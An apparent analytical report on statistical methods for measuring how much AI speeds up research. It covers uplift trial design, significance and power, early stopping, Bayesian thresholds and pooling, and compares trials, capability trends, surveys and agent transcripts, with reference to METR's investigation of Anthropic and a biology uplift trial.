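For a fixed number of tasks, raising a trial's power also raises its false-alarm rate. With 96 tasks per arm, a trial with a 5% false-alarm rate has 80% power, so it would miss a true 2.5x speedup one time in five. Accepting a 20% false-alarm rate raises power to 95%, and the trial would then miss that speedup one time in twenty.

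The 0.5% significance level comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which recommends it for new causal claims because early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data. It allows less strict levels for direct replications and for preregistered trials with over 1,000 people per group. It also recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant.

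When there are no data from similar studies, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With a σ of 0.62, this is a speedup of about 1.2x to 1.3x. Detecting it at the 0.5% level would take 296 tasks per arm for the smaller effect and 167 for the larger.

A strict significance level gives more protection against false positives when the claim being tested is less plausible to begin with. If only one in eleven tested claims is true, 38% of significant results would be false at the 5% level, compared with 6% at the 0.5% level. If half the claims are true, only 6% of significant results would be false even at the 5% level. The claim that AI speeds up these engineers is now fairly plausible before any trial, so the case for using the 0.5% level is weaker for that claim than for a surprising one such as a 10x speedup.

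*Relevant significance?* (Senn, 2025) distinguishes the difference that researchers would be happy to find from the larger difference that they would not want to miss, and recommends using the larger one in power calculations. A trial with 80% power to detect a 1.5x speedup against no speedup can succeed without observing 1.5x, because any estimate above about 1.33x will be significant.

### Strict and lenient standards for an early warning

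A warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. If the first response is cheap and reversible, such as running a larger trial or starting work on safeguards, a false alarm does little harm and a 20% false-alarm rate may be sensible. If the response is to stop training a model, the company and its regulator will probably want stronger evidence.

Cancer researchers often accept weaker evidence in phase II trials, which help decide whether a treatment deserves a larger phase III trial. Haslam, Olivier and Prasad (2023), in *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, reviewed 186 such trials. About 25% used a one-sided significance level of 10%, and another 9% used a higher one. The protocol *Daily irradiation versus irradiation at two- to three-day intervals in stereotactic radiotherapy* sets a two-sided significance level of 20% for a 70-patient trial,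 but treats a positive result as inconclusive until a phase III trial confirms it.

A lenient standard doesn't always make a trial quick. *Clinical trial design for primary brain tumors* gives an example of a trial that would need about 158 patients and 20 to 40 months of recruitment even with a one-sided 10% significance level. If an AI company's trial took that long, the company would probably have replaced the models it tested by the time it had results.

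Haslam and colleagues worry that lenient standards send ineffective drugs into further testing and expose more patients to them. They also found that 27% of the trials drew a positive conclusion even though the main result was negative or unclear. A company could make the equivalent mistake by announcing a weak signal of a 2x speedup as fact, or by treating no signal as reassurance.

Frequent testing strengthens the case for a strict standard. Suppose a company tests six new models a year and the true speedup stays at exactly 2x. The company would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm that year if each trial had a 20% false-alarm rate, compared with 14% at the usual 2.5%. This is the worst case, though. If the true speedup were 1.6x, the lenient trial with 44 tasks per arm would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time, or about 3% over the year.

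The company could also combine the standards by running 44 tasks per arm as a screen and following any positive result with a new trial of 122 per arm at the usual standard. If the true speedup were exactly 2x, both trials would wrongly indicate a higher speedup only 0.5% of the time. But a true 2.5x speedup would pass both only 64% of the time. Enlarging the screen to 96 tasks per arm would raise this to 76%. The company could begin preparing safeguards after the screen, so they would be ready if the second trial confirmed the result.

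### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A biology trial shows how easily readers could mistake weak evidence for reassurance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and one arm could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks that represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

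Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759). If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, that arm would have had the higher success rate.

The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These figures aren't speedup multiples. The result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

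The trial had looked large enough beforehand because Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given 90% power with about 75 people per arm. The tasks proved much harder than expected. Given the success rate in the internet-only arm, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 6.6% to 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. Reliably detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would have taken about 320 people per arm.

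Other results in the trial suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. The AI arm did worse only at completing the molecular cloning task, for which the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials.

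After seeing that so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to the combined data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio was above 1. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, also describes a positive but non-significant trend.

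The model's interval is evidence against very large effects of mid-2025 AI on novices. But if a rule required safeguards once AI doubled the success rate, this trial would not establish whether they were required. If the estimate is roughly log-normal, it implies about a 13% probability that AI more than doubled success on a typical task. A company would therefore introduce the safeguards if its policy was to act unless a trial ruled out a doubling, but not if it acted only on proof of one.

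### What Luca Righetti learned from the biology trial

Luca Righetti, one of the biology trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that careful trials take much longer than companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether faster benchmark tests still predict real effects. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable, so it wouldn't suit a model whose weights anyone can download.

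Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million and required four people's dedicated work for over a year. It cost about $12,000 per participant, but he says most costs are fixed, so doubling the number of participants shouldn't double the price.

Righetti also expects the most important future trials to be harder. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Trials of AI research have both problems.

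Even a well-run trial may underestimate what people could do with AI, because participants may not have learned to use it well. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Righetti therefore wants policymakers to consider other evidence too. He also recommends recording experts' predictions before a trial, because the result is more informative when readers know what experts expected. Most experts had expected a larger effect in the biology trial, and several lowered their estimates of current risk after the result.

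Lastly, he advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Recent safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a trial takes three months and safeguards take another six, a company that waits for the result won't have safeguards until nine months after the trial begins. It could instead start building them at a lower threshold or on weaker evidence, and apply the strict standard only to the decision to deploy them.

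### Exaggeration in small trials

Requiring statistical significance also makes reported speedups too large on average. With a standard error of 0.079, an estimate must be at least 1.17x to be significantly above 1x. If the true speedup is 1.1x, every significant estimate overstates it. About 23% of such trials would find a significant speedup, and those estimates would average 1.22x.

The problem is worse in small trials because only a very lucky result passes the test. The table again assumes a true speedup of 1.1x.

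| Tasks per arm | Smallest significant speedup | Chance of finding one | Average significant speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.41x | 8% | 1.53x |
| 100 | 1.19x | 19% | 1.25x |
| 400 | 1.09x | 58% | 1.13x |
| 1,000 | 1.06x | 93% | 1.10x |

This selection effect also appears when we use a trial to compare the speedup with a threshold. If the true speedup is 2.2x, trials with a standard error of 0.079 that show it is above 2x will give an average estimate of 2.4x. If it is 1.8x, trials that show it is below 2x will give an average estimate of 1.6x.

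An exaggerated estimate causes trouble when people reuse it, though it doesn't change the false-alarm rate of a single planned decision. If a trial with 25 tasks per arm estimates a 1.53x speedup when the true speedup is 1.1x, a team planning a follow-up to detect 1.53x would run 34 tasks per arm. Detecting 1.1x takes 665 per arm, so the follow-up would probably find nothing significant, and the team might wrongly conclude that the speedup had disappeared.

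*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that effects in replications of social and behavioural science studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals. A company should therefore be cautious about relying on a single striking result, especially if it chose that result from several teams or types of task. Publishing every planned trial, whatever its result, removes this selection.

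### Stopping a trial early

A sequential trial lets the team look at the results at planned points and stop if they are already clear. The team can't apply the usual 5% test each time, because doing so after each fifth of the data comes in would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

The O'Brien–Fleming method, a common solution from medical statistics, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early and leaves the final test almost unchanged. Suppose a team plans 123 tasks per arm to compare the speedup with a threshold of 2x and checks the results once, halfway through. It would stop at that point only if the estimate was at least 2.8 standard errors from the threshold, which here means below about 1.46x or above about 2.74x. At the end, it would require 1.98 standard errors instead of 1.96. Planning for the early check adds only about one task to each arm.

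| True speedup | Chance of stopping halfway |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 96% |
| 1.4x | 65% |
| 1.6x | 21% |

Early stopping therefore saves the most tasks when the speedup is far from the threshold. At the 1.6x speedup the trial was designed for, it saves only about 10% of tasks on average. Other methods, such as Pocock's, make early stopping easier but need a larger maximum sample.

Results from trials that stop early also tend to be exaggerated, for the same reason as other selected results. When tasks are long, those that finish before the halfway look are disproportionately the quick ones, so the team should base the look on all tasks started by a certain date and account for those still running. If participants are learning or the model changes during the trial, early results may also differ from later ones for reasons other than chance.

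METR's post mentions a possible "continuous" trial that would recruit new participants as new models appear. This could suit a company that needs constant evidence. The company would have to decide in advance how often to test the results and whether each test concerns one model or several. Otherwise, repeated testing would again increase false alarms.

### Stating the probability that the speedup is above the threshold

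Policymakers may prefer a statement such as "the speedup is 70% likely to be above 2x" to being told whether the result is statistically significant. A confidence interval doesn't provide this probability. Calculating it requires a Bayesian analysis, which combines the trial data with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible different speedups seemed before the trial.

If the prior is uniform over log speedups, an estimate of 1.6x with a standard error of 0.079 on the log scale gives a 79% probability that the speedup is above 1.5x and a 0.2% probability that it is above 2x. With the same standard error, the estimate would have to be about 2.08x to make a speedup above 2x 70% likely.

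The choice of prior can change these probabilities considerably. The table shows the probability that the speedup is above 1.5x, given a trial estimate of 1.6x. Both priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale.

| Prior centred on | 25 tasks per arm | 123 tasks per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 32% | 64% |
| 2x | 89% | 90% |

In the smaller trial, the choice of prior could easily decide whether the company acts. The company should therefore publish its prior before the trial and report how the result changes under other reasonable priors. A prior can include information from earlier trials, which may reduce the number of tasks the new trial needs. A prior centred on small effects also pulls down exaggerated estimates.

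Probabilities make it easier to weigh the harm from each kind of error. If failing to act above the threshold is four times as bad as acting unnecessarily below it, the company should act whenever the probability of being above it exceeds 20%. With the flat prior, acting only when a 95% interval lies entirely above the threshold means waiting for a probability of 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed warning. Acting unless the interval lies entirely below the threshold makes sense only if a missed warning is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Few companies or governments would choose either ratio deliberately, which is a good reason to set error rates explicitly instead of copying the 5% convention.

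A company that checks its results five times and stops the first time the probability that the speedup is above the threshold exceeds 97.5% would raise more false alarms than a company that checks once, even though the analysis is Bayesian. With a flat prior, this stopping rule is equivalent to waiting for the interval to exclude the threshold.

### Pooling several trials

When one company can't run enough tasks, several could combine their results. If four companies each run 31 tasks per arm, each trial has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large for a company to learn much from its own result. The average of the four results has a standard error of about 0.079, which matches that of METR's first trial.

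This assumes that the true speedup is the same at every company. If it varies between companies with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, the standard error for the average company is about 0.127. A pooled estimate of 1.6x would then have an interval from 1.2x to 2.1x, which no longer excludes 2x. Four trials are also too few to estimate that variation well. It was similarly unclear how much the effect varied across the three companies whose results Cui and colleagues combined.

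An analysis can also pool the tasks within one trial. For the biology trial's core sequence, the model by Hong and colleagues gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On the logarithmic scale, this interval is about half as wide as the one based only on who completed the sequence, a reduction that would otherwise have required nearly four times as many participants. The narrower interval depends on the assumption that AI's effect on one laboratory task is informative about its effect on the others. Since the team chose the model after seeing the results, another trial should test its estimate.

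*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report averages, standard deviations and group sizes, and share data on individual participants, so that results from different trials can be pooled. AI companies would also need to use the same definition of speedup, test comparable models, and include trials that found no significant speedup. If 100 small trials measured a true 1.1x speedup and only those with significant speedups were pooled, the combined estimate would be about 1.5x, with a deceptively narrow interval.

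## From task speed to research pace, and what surveys and trend data add

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, which can differ greatly from task speed because AI does not speed up every part of research. For example, AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still take three days to run.

Numbers below without a named source are calculations. The trial calculations assume a task noise σ of 0.62 in both arms, 5% significance and 80% power.

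### From a task speedup to a project speedup

Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, and the team spends 40 of them waiting for computing power. If AI makes the other 60 days of work twice as fast, the project takes 70 days, a speedup of 1.43x. If AI makes that work three times as fast, the project takes 60 days, a speedup of 1.67x.

Let *u* be the share of the original time that AI doesn't affect, and R the total-time speedup on the rest. Then:

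project speedup = 1/(*u* + (1 − *u*)/R)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When *u* is 40%, the project speedup can't exceed 2.5x however good AI becomes. Reaching 2x requires a 6x speedup on the affected work when *u* is 40%, but only 2.7x when *u* is 20%.

A trial needs 37 tasks per arm to tell a 3x task speedup from a 2x one. With the same noise, a trial that timed whole projects would need about 254 projects per arm to distinguish the corresponding project speedups, 1.67x and 1.43x. Timing tasks and converting the result to a project speedup therefore requires a much smaller trial.

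The conversion needs a good estimate of *u*, however, because being unsure of *u* by ten percentage points can matter as much as all the random error in a trial as precise as METR's first one. Suppose such a trial finds a 2x task speedup, with an interval from 1.7x to 2.3x. If *u* is exactly 40%, the project speedup is between 1.33x and 1.52x. If the task speedup is exactly 2x but *u* could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the project speedup is between 1.33x and 1.54x.

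It also matters when the team measures *u*. If researchers spend 40% of their time waiting while using AI that doubles the speed of their other work, the project speedup is 1.6x, because waiting took up a smaller share of their time before AI. If the 40% had been measured before AI, the speedup would be 1.43x.

The formula assumes the team does one thing at a time. A researcher who works on a second project while waiting loses less time, so her overall speedup could be closer to 2x. The second project doesn't help if both need the same chips, because faster coding would then only lengthen the queue. AI might also reduce the waiting, such as by finding a bug before a large run starts.

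Finally, people may change how much of each kind of work they do. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 post, METR researcher Kwa argued that this plausibly means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. He presented this as his own opinion and said others at METR disagree.

One commenter on the post imagined a researcher who spent half their time on work other than coding before AI, and whose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. That researcher couldn't more than double their code output without wasting some of the extra code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the extra code isn't very useful. These two explanations have opposite implications for research speed.

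### Why doubling progress may take far more than doubling researchers' speed

Economists often model research as a combination of labour and computing power, where more of one can partly replace the other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this approach to estimate how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Her argument has three steps:

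1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. In Anthropic's example, where doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold if computing power still only triples. That is three times their usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple Cobb–Douglas model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it 2x to 3x as fast therefore requires a 4x to 9x speedup in labour.
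3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that about 10x may be necessary by now, but calls this very uncertain.

The table compares Amdahl's law with this model, leaving out the model's third step. The last column assumes that algorithms supply half of baseline progress, as in Anthropic's example.

| Speedup of researchers' work | Project speedup if 40% of time is unaffected | Algorithmic progress, Cobb–Douglas | Overall AI progress, Cobb–Douglas |
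| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.22x | 1.11x |
| 2x | 1.43x | 1.41x | 1.21x |
| 3x | 1.67x | 1.73x | 1.37x |
| 4x | 1.82x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 2.14x | 3x | 2x |
| 12x | 2.22x | 3.46x | 2.23x |

For task speedups up to about 3x, the second and third columns nearly agree, so the choice of model hardly matters. At 9x they differ widely, because Amdahl's law caps the overall speedup while the Cobb–Douglas model lets it keep growing.

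If the last column is roughly right, a trial that found a 3x speedup would be evidence that AI's help to researchers had *not* doubled AI progress. Random error would be a minor problem for speedups this large, since telling 9x from 4x takes only about 10 tasks per arm. The harder problem would be finding researchers willing to spend nine hours on a task they could finish in one hour with AI.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

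The other approach is to measure progress directly. On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

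The 1.9x estimate mentioned earlier (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) compares how fast AECI has grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew before then. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

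METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, AI alone would give a speedup of about 1.7x. With the same share, AI alone would give about 1.2x if the total were 1.3x, and about 2.6x if the total were 3x.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published 1.9x is therefore only part of the case, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI are among the redactions. (She works at METR but was not part of the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report.)

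Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the question that matters most to the threshold.

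Anthropic's own system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a slightly lower acceleration of 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The difference between 1.7x and 1.9x is well within METR's margin of error, so it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up further.

The company's August risk report raised a similar problem. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speedup above 2x plausible, and that METR calculated from that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. An uplift trial would need about 26,000 tasks per arm to show that a true speedup of 1.97x was below 2x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in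 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Reactions differed mainly in how surprising people found the result. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already passed its threshold, and called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported only a slight change of view, and pointed out that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x in its Opus 5.5 system card six weeks earlier. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

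### How to estimate a change in trend

The simplest method is to plot each model's score against its date, fit one line to the models before the change and another to those after it, and divide the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration is 1.9x.

A short period contains few models, and they are close together in time, so one that happens to score a little too high can tilt the line a lot. The table shows how the interval narrows with time if the true acceleration is 2x. Its assumptions are a known baseline of 10 points a year, a new model every two months, and scores that scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points.

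| Time since the change | Models | Typical 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.3x to 3.7x |
| 12 months | 6 | 1.4x to 2.6x |
| 24 months | 12 | 1.8x to 2.2x |

Doubling the period reduces the error by almost a factor of three, because there are twice as many models and they are spread over twice as much time. But a company can only lengthen the period by waiting, so it may not know whether progress has doubled until well after the doubling began.

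The last few models have the most influence on the estimate. In the 12-month example, raising only the final model's score by 2 points would raise the estimate from 2x to about 2.2x. Including unreleased models in the data can therefore change the result. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.16 on the log scale. An uplift trial with 30 tasks per arm would have the same random error but would measure something quite different.

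The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4x. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, which would make its later progress look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

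A slow baseline would also exaggerate the acceleration. If normal progress were 12 points a year instead of 10, the 2x in the example would become 1.7x. Infobae reports that METR considers it possible that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

Measured acceleration also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. If AI improves fastest at coding, the two indices could show different accelerations for the same models. Both could also miss slower progress on work that is hard to grade. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is less informative about choosing a research question than about solving one.

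Before dividing one slope by another, an analyst should check that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does this by fitting several kinds of curve, such as a straight line and one that steepens over time, and testing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This test makes an analyst less likely to mistake random scatter for a change, but it doesn't identify what caused the acceleration.

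### Why a trend can't show that AI was the cause

Epoch attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can therefore steepen the trend even if AI does none of the research. More staff, better data or a lucky discovery could do the same.

Unlike a trial, a trend has no control group, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in the same year without AI. So METR has to rule out other explanations one by one. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

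More data would make the slope more precise but wouldn't separate these causes. Even if the acceleration were known to be exactly 1.9x, AI's contribution could be about 1.7x if it caused 80% of the increase, or 1.45x if it caused half.

A company could estimate the speedup in research by giving some randomly chosen teams a new model several months before the others and comparing the teams' progress over that period. But companies have few teams, so the estimate would probably be imprecise. It would probably also be too low, because a good idea from one team soon spreads to the rest.

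### What a survey of 349 people measured

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask about research speed. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them 3x as fast. But when METR asked in three ways how much AI increased the value respondents produced, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

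Low-value work like the interactive chart discussed earlier can inflate the speed figure. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, her speedup for the week is 3.9x, even though the value of her work may have barely changed.

Anyone using such a survey to judge research speed should therefore start from the value figures. These figures are still estimates for individuals, so they leave out work that AI does on its own and delays elsewhere in the organisation.

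METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers:

- Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer, but there was a meaningful gap between them.
- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew how wrong developers had been in the 2025 trial.
- METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.
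- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part.

A larger sample would not fix these problems. If the logarithms of people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, a survey of 349 people that finds a median of 3x has an interval of about 2.7x to 3.3x. With 100 times as many people, the interval would be 2.97x to 3.03x. But if everyone overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true median would be 2x, and the larger survey would still find about 3x, with a narrower interval.

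In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

By October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

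Cotra points out that 12x is close to the labour speedup she calculated from METR's trend. I don't think we can learn much from this agreement. With 40% of the work unaffected, a task speedup of 4x gives a project speedup of 1.8x, and an unlimited task speedup gives 2.5x. METR's interval for the trend, 1.5x to 2.8x, contains this whole range, so staff could have reported almost any task speedup from 4x upwards and still appeared to agree with the trend.

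Repeated surveys could be more useful, because if people always overstate their speedup by the same factor, that factor cancels when we compare two years. METR's respondents estimated an increase in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. But they gave all three answers at once, so the first depends on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their later answers with the forecasts. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using AI.

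### Agent transcripts as an upper bound

Companies also have records of what their AI agents did. In a February 2026 study, METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code, to see whether such records could replace other ways of estimating productivity gains. METR's *Notes* describes the study as an attempt to find an upper bound on those gains.

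The idea is to estimate how long the work in each transcript would have taken a person without AI, then compare that with the time people actually spent. Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week directing agents, and the agents' work would have taken her 40 hours by hand, a speedup of 5x on that work. Including the other 32 hours, her week's work would have taken 72 hours without AI, so the speedup for the week is 1.8x.

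Even the 1.8x is probably too high as a measure of value, because people give agents work they would never have done by hand. If half the agents' output was of this kind and had no value, the engineer could have done the useful work herself in 52 hours, so the speedup would be 1.3x.

The result is an upper bound only if the estimates of unaided time aren't too low and the transcripts cover all the ways AI helped. If the engineer also used a chatbot to plan her experiments, for example, the coding transcripts wouldn't show that benefit.

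As in a survey, collecting more records doesn't remove an error they all share. If the estimates of unaided time scatter with a standard deviation of 1.05, as METR's estimates for its benchmark tasks did, averaging the logarithms of 5,305 independent estimates reduces the random error to about 3%. But if the estimates are consistently 50% too long, the calculated speedup on those tasks will still be 50% too high.

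### Comparing and combining the methods

The margins in this table come from the examples above and cover only random error.

| Method | What it measures | Example of a 95% margin | Main source of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uplift trial | time people take on assigned tasks | 17% with 123 tasks per arm | people withhold tasks or refuse to work without AI |
| Trend in capabilities | pace of progress on benchmarks | 1.5x to 2.8x around an estimate of 1.9x | other causes of faster progress, and the choice of baseline and benchmarks |
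| Survey | how much people think AI helps them | 11% with 349 people | shared misjudgement |
| Agent transcripts | estimated time saved on recorded work | 3% with 5,305 transcripts | work that nobody would have done by hand, and errors in estimating unaided time |

The methods with the smallest margins are not the most reliable. Surveys and transcripts have small random errors because the data are easy to collect, but random error is the least important part of their uncertainty. The trend has the largest margin of the four, but it is the only one that directly measures something close to what Anthropic's threshold describes.

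A trial could still help explain a trend. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. If so, and if AI accounts for a multiple of about 1.7x, the speedup on the tasks where AI helps should be at least 1.7x, because unaffected work can only lower the overall figure.

If an unbiased trial with a representative set of Anthropic's research tasks found a speedup of 1.3x, with an interval from 1.1x to 1.5x, assistance would be unlikely to explain most of the acceleration. METR would then have to reconsider autonomous work and causes other than AI. A result of 5x would be compatible with METR's explanation but wouldn't confirm it. It would imply a project speedup of 1.9x if 40% of the work were unaffected, but only about 1.5x if 60% were.
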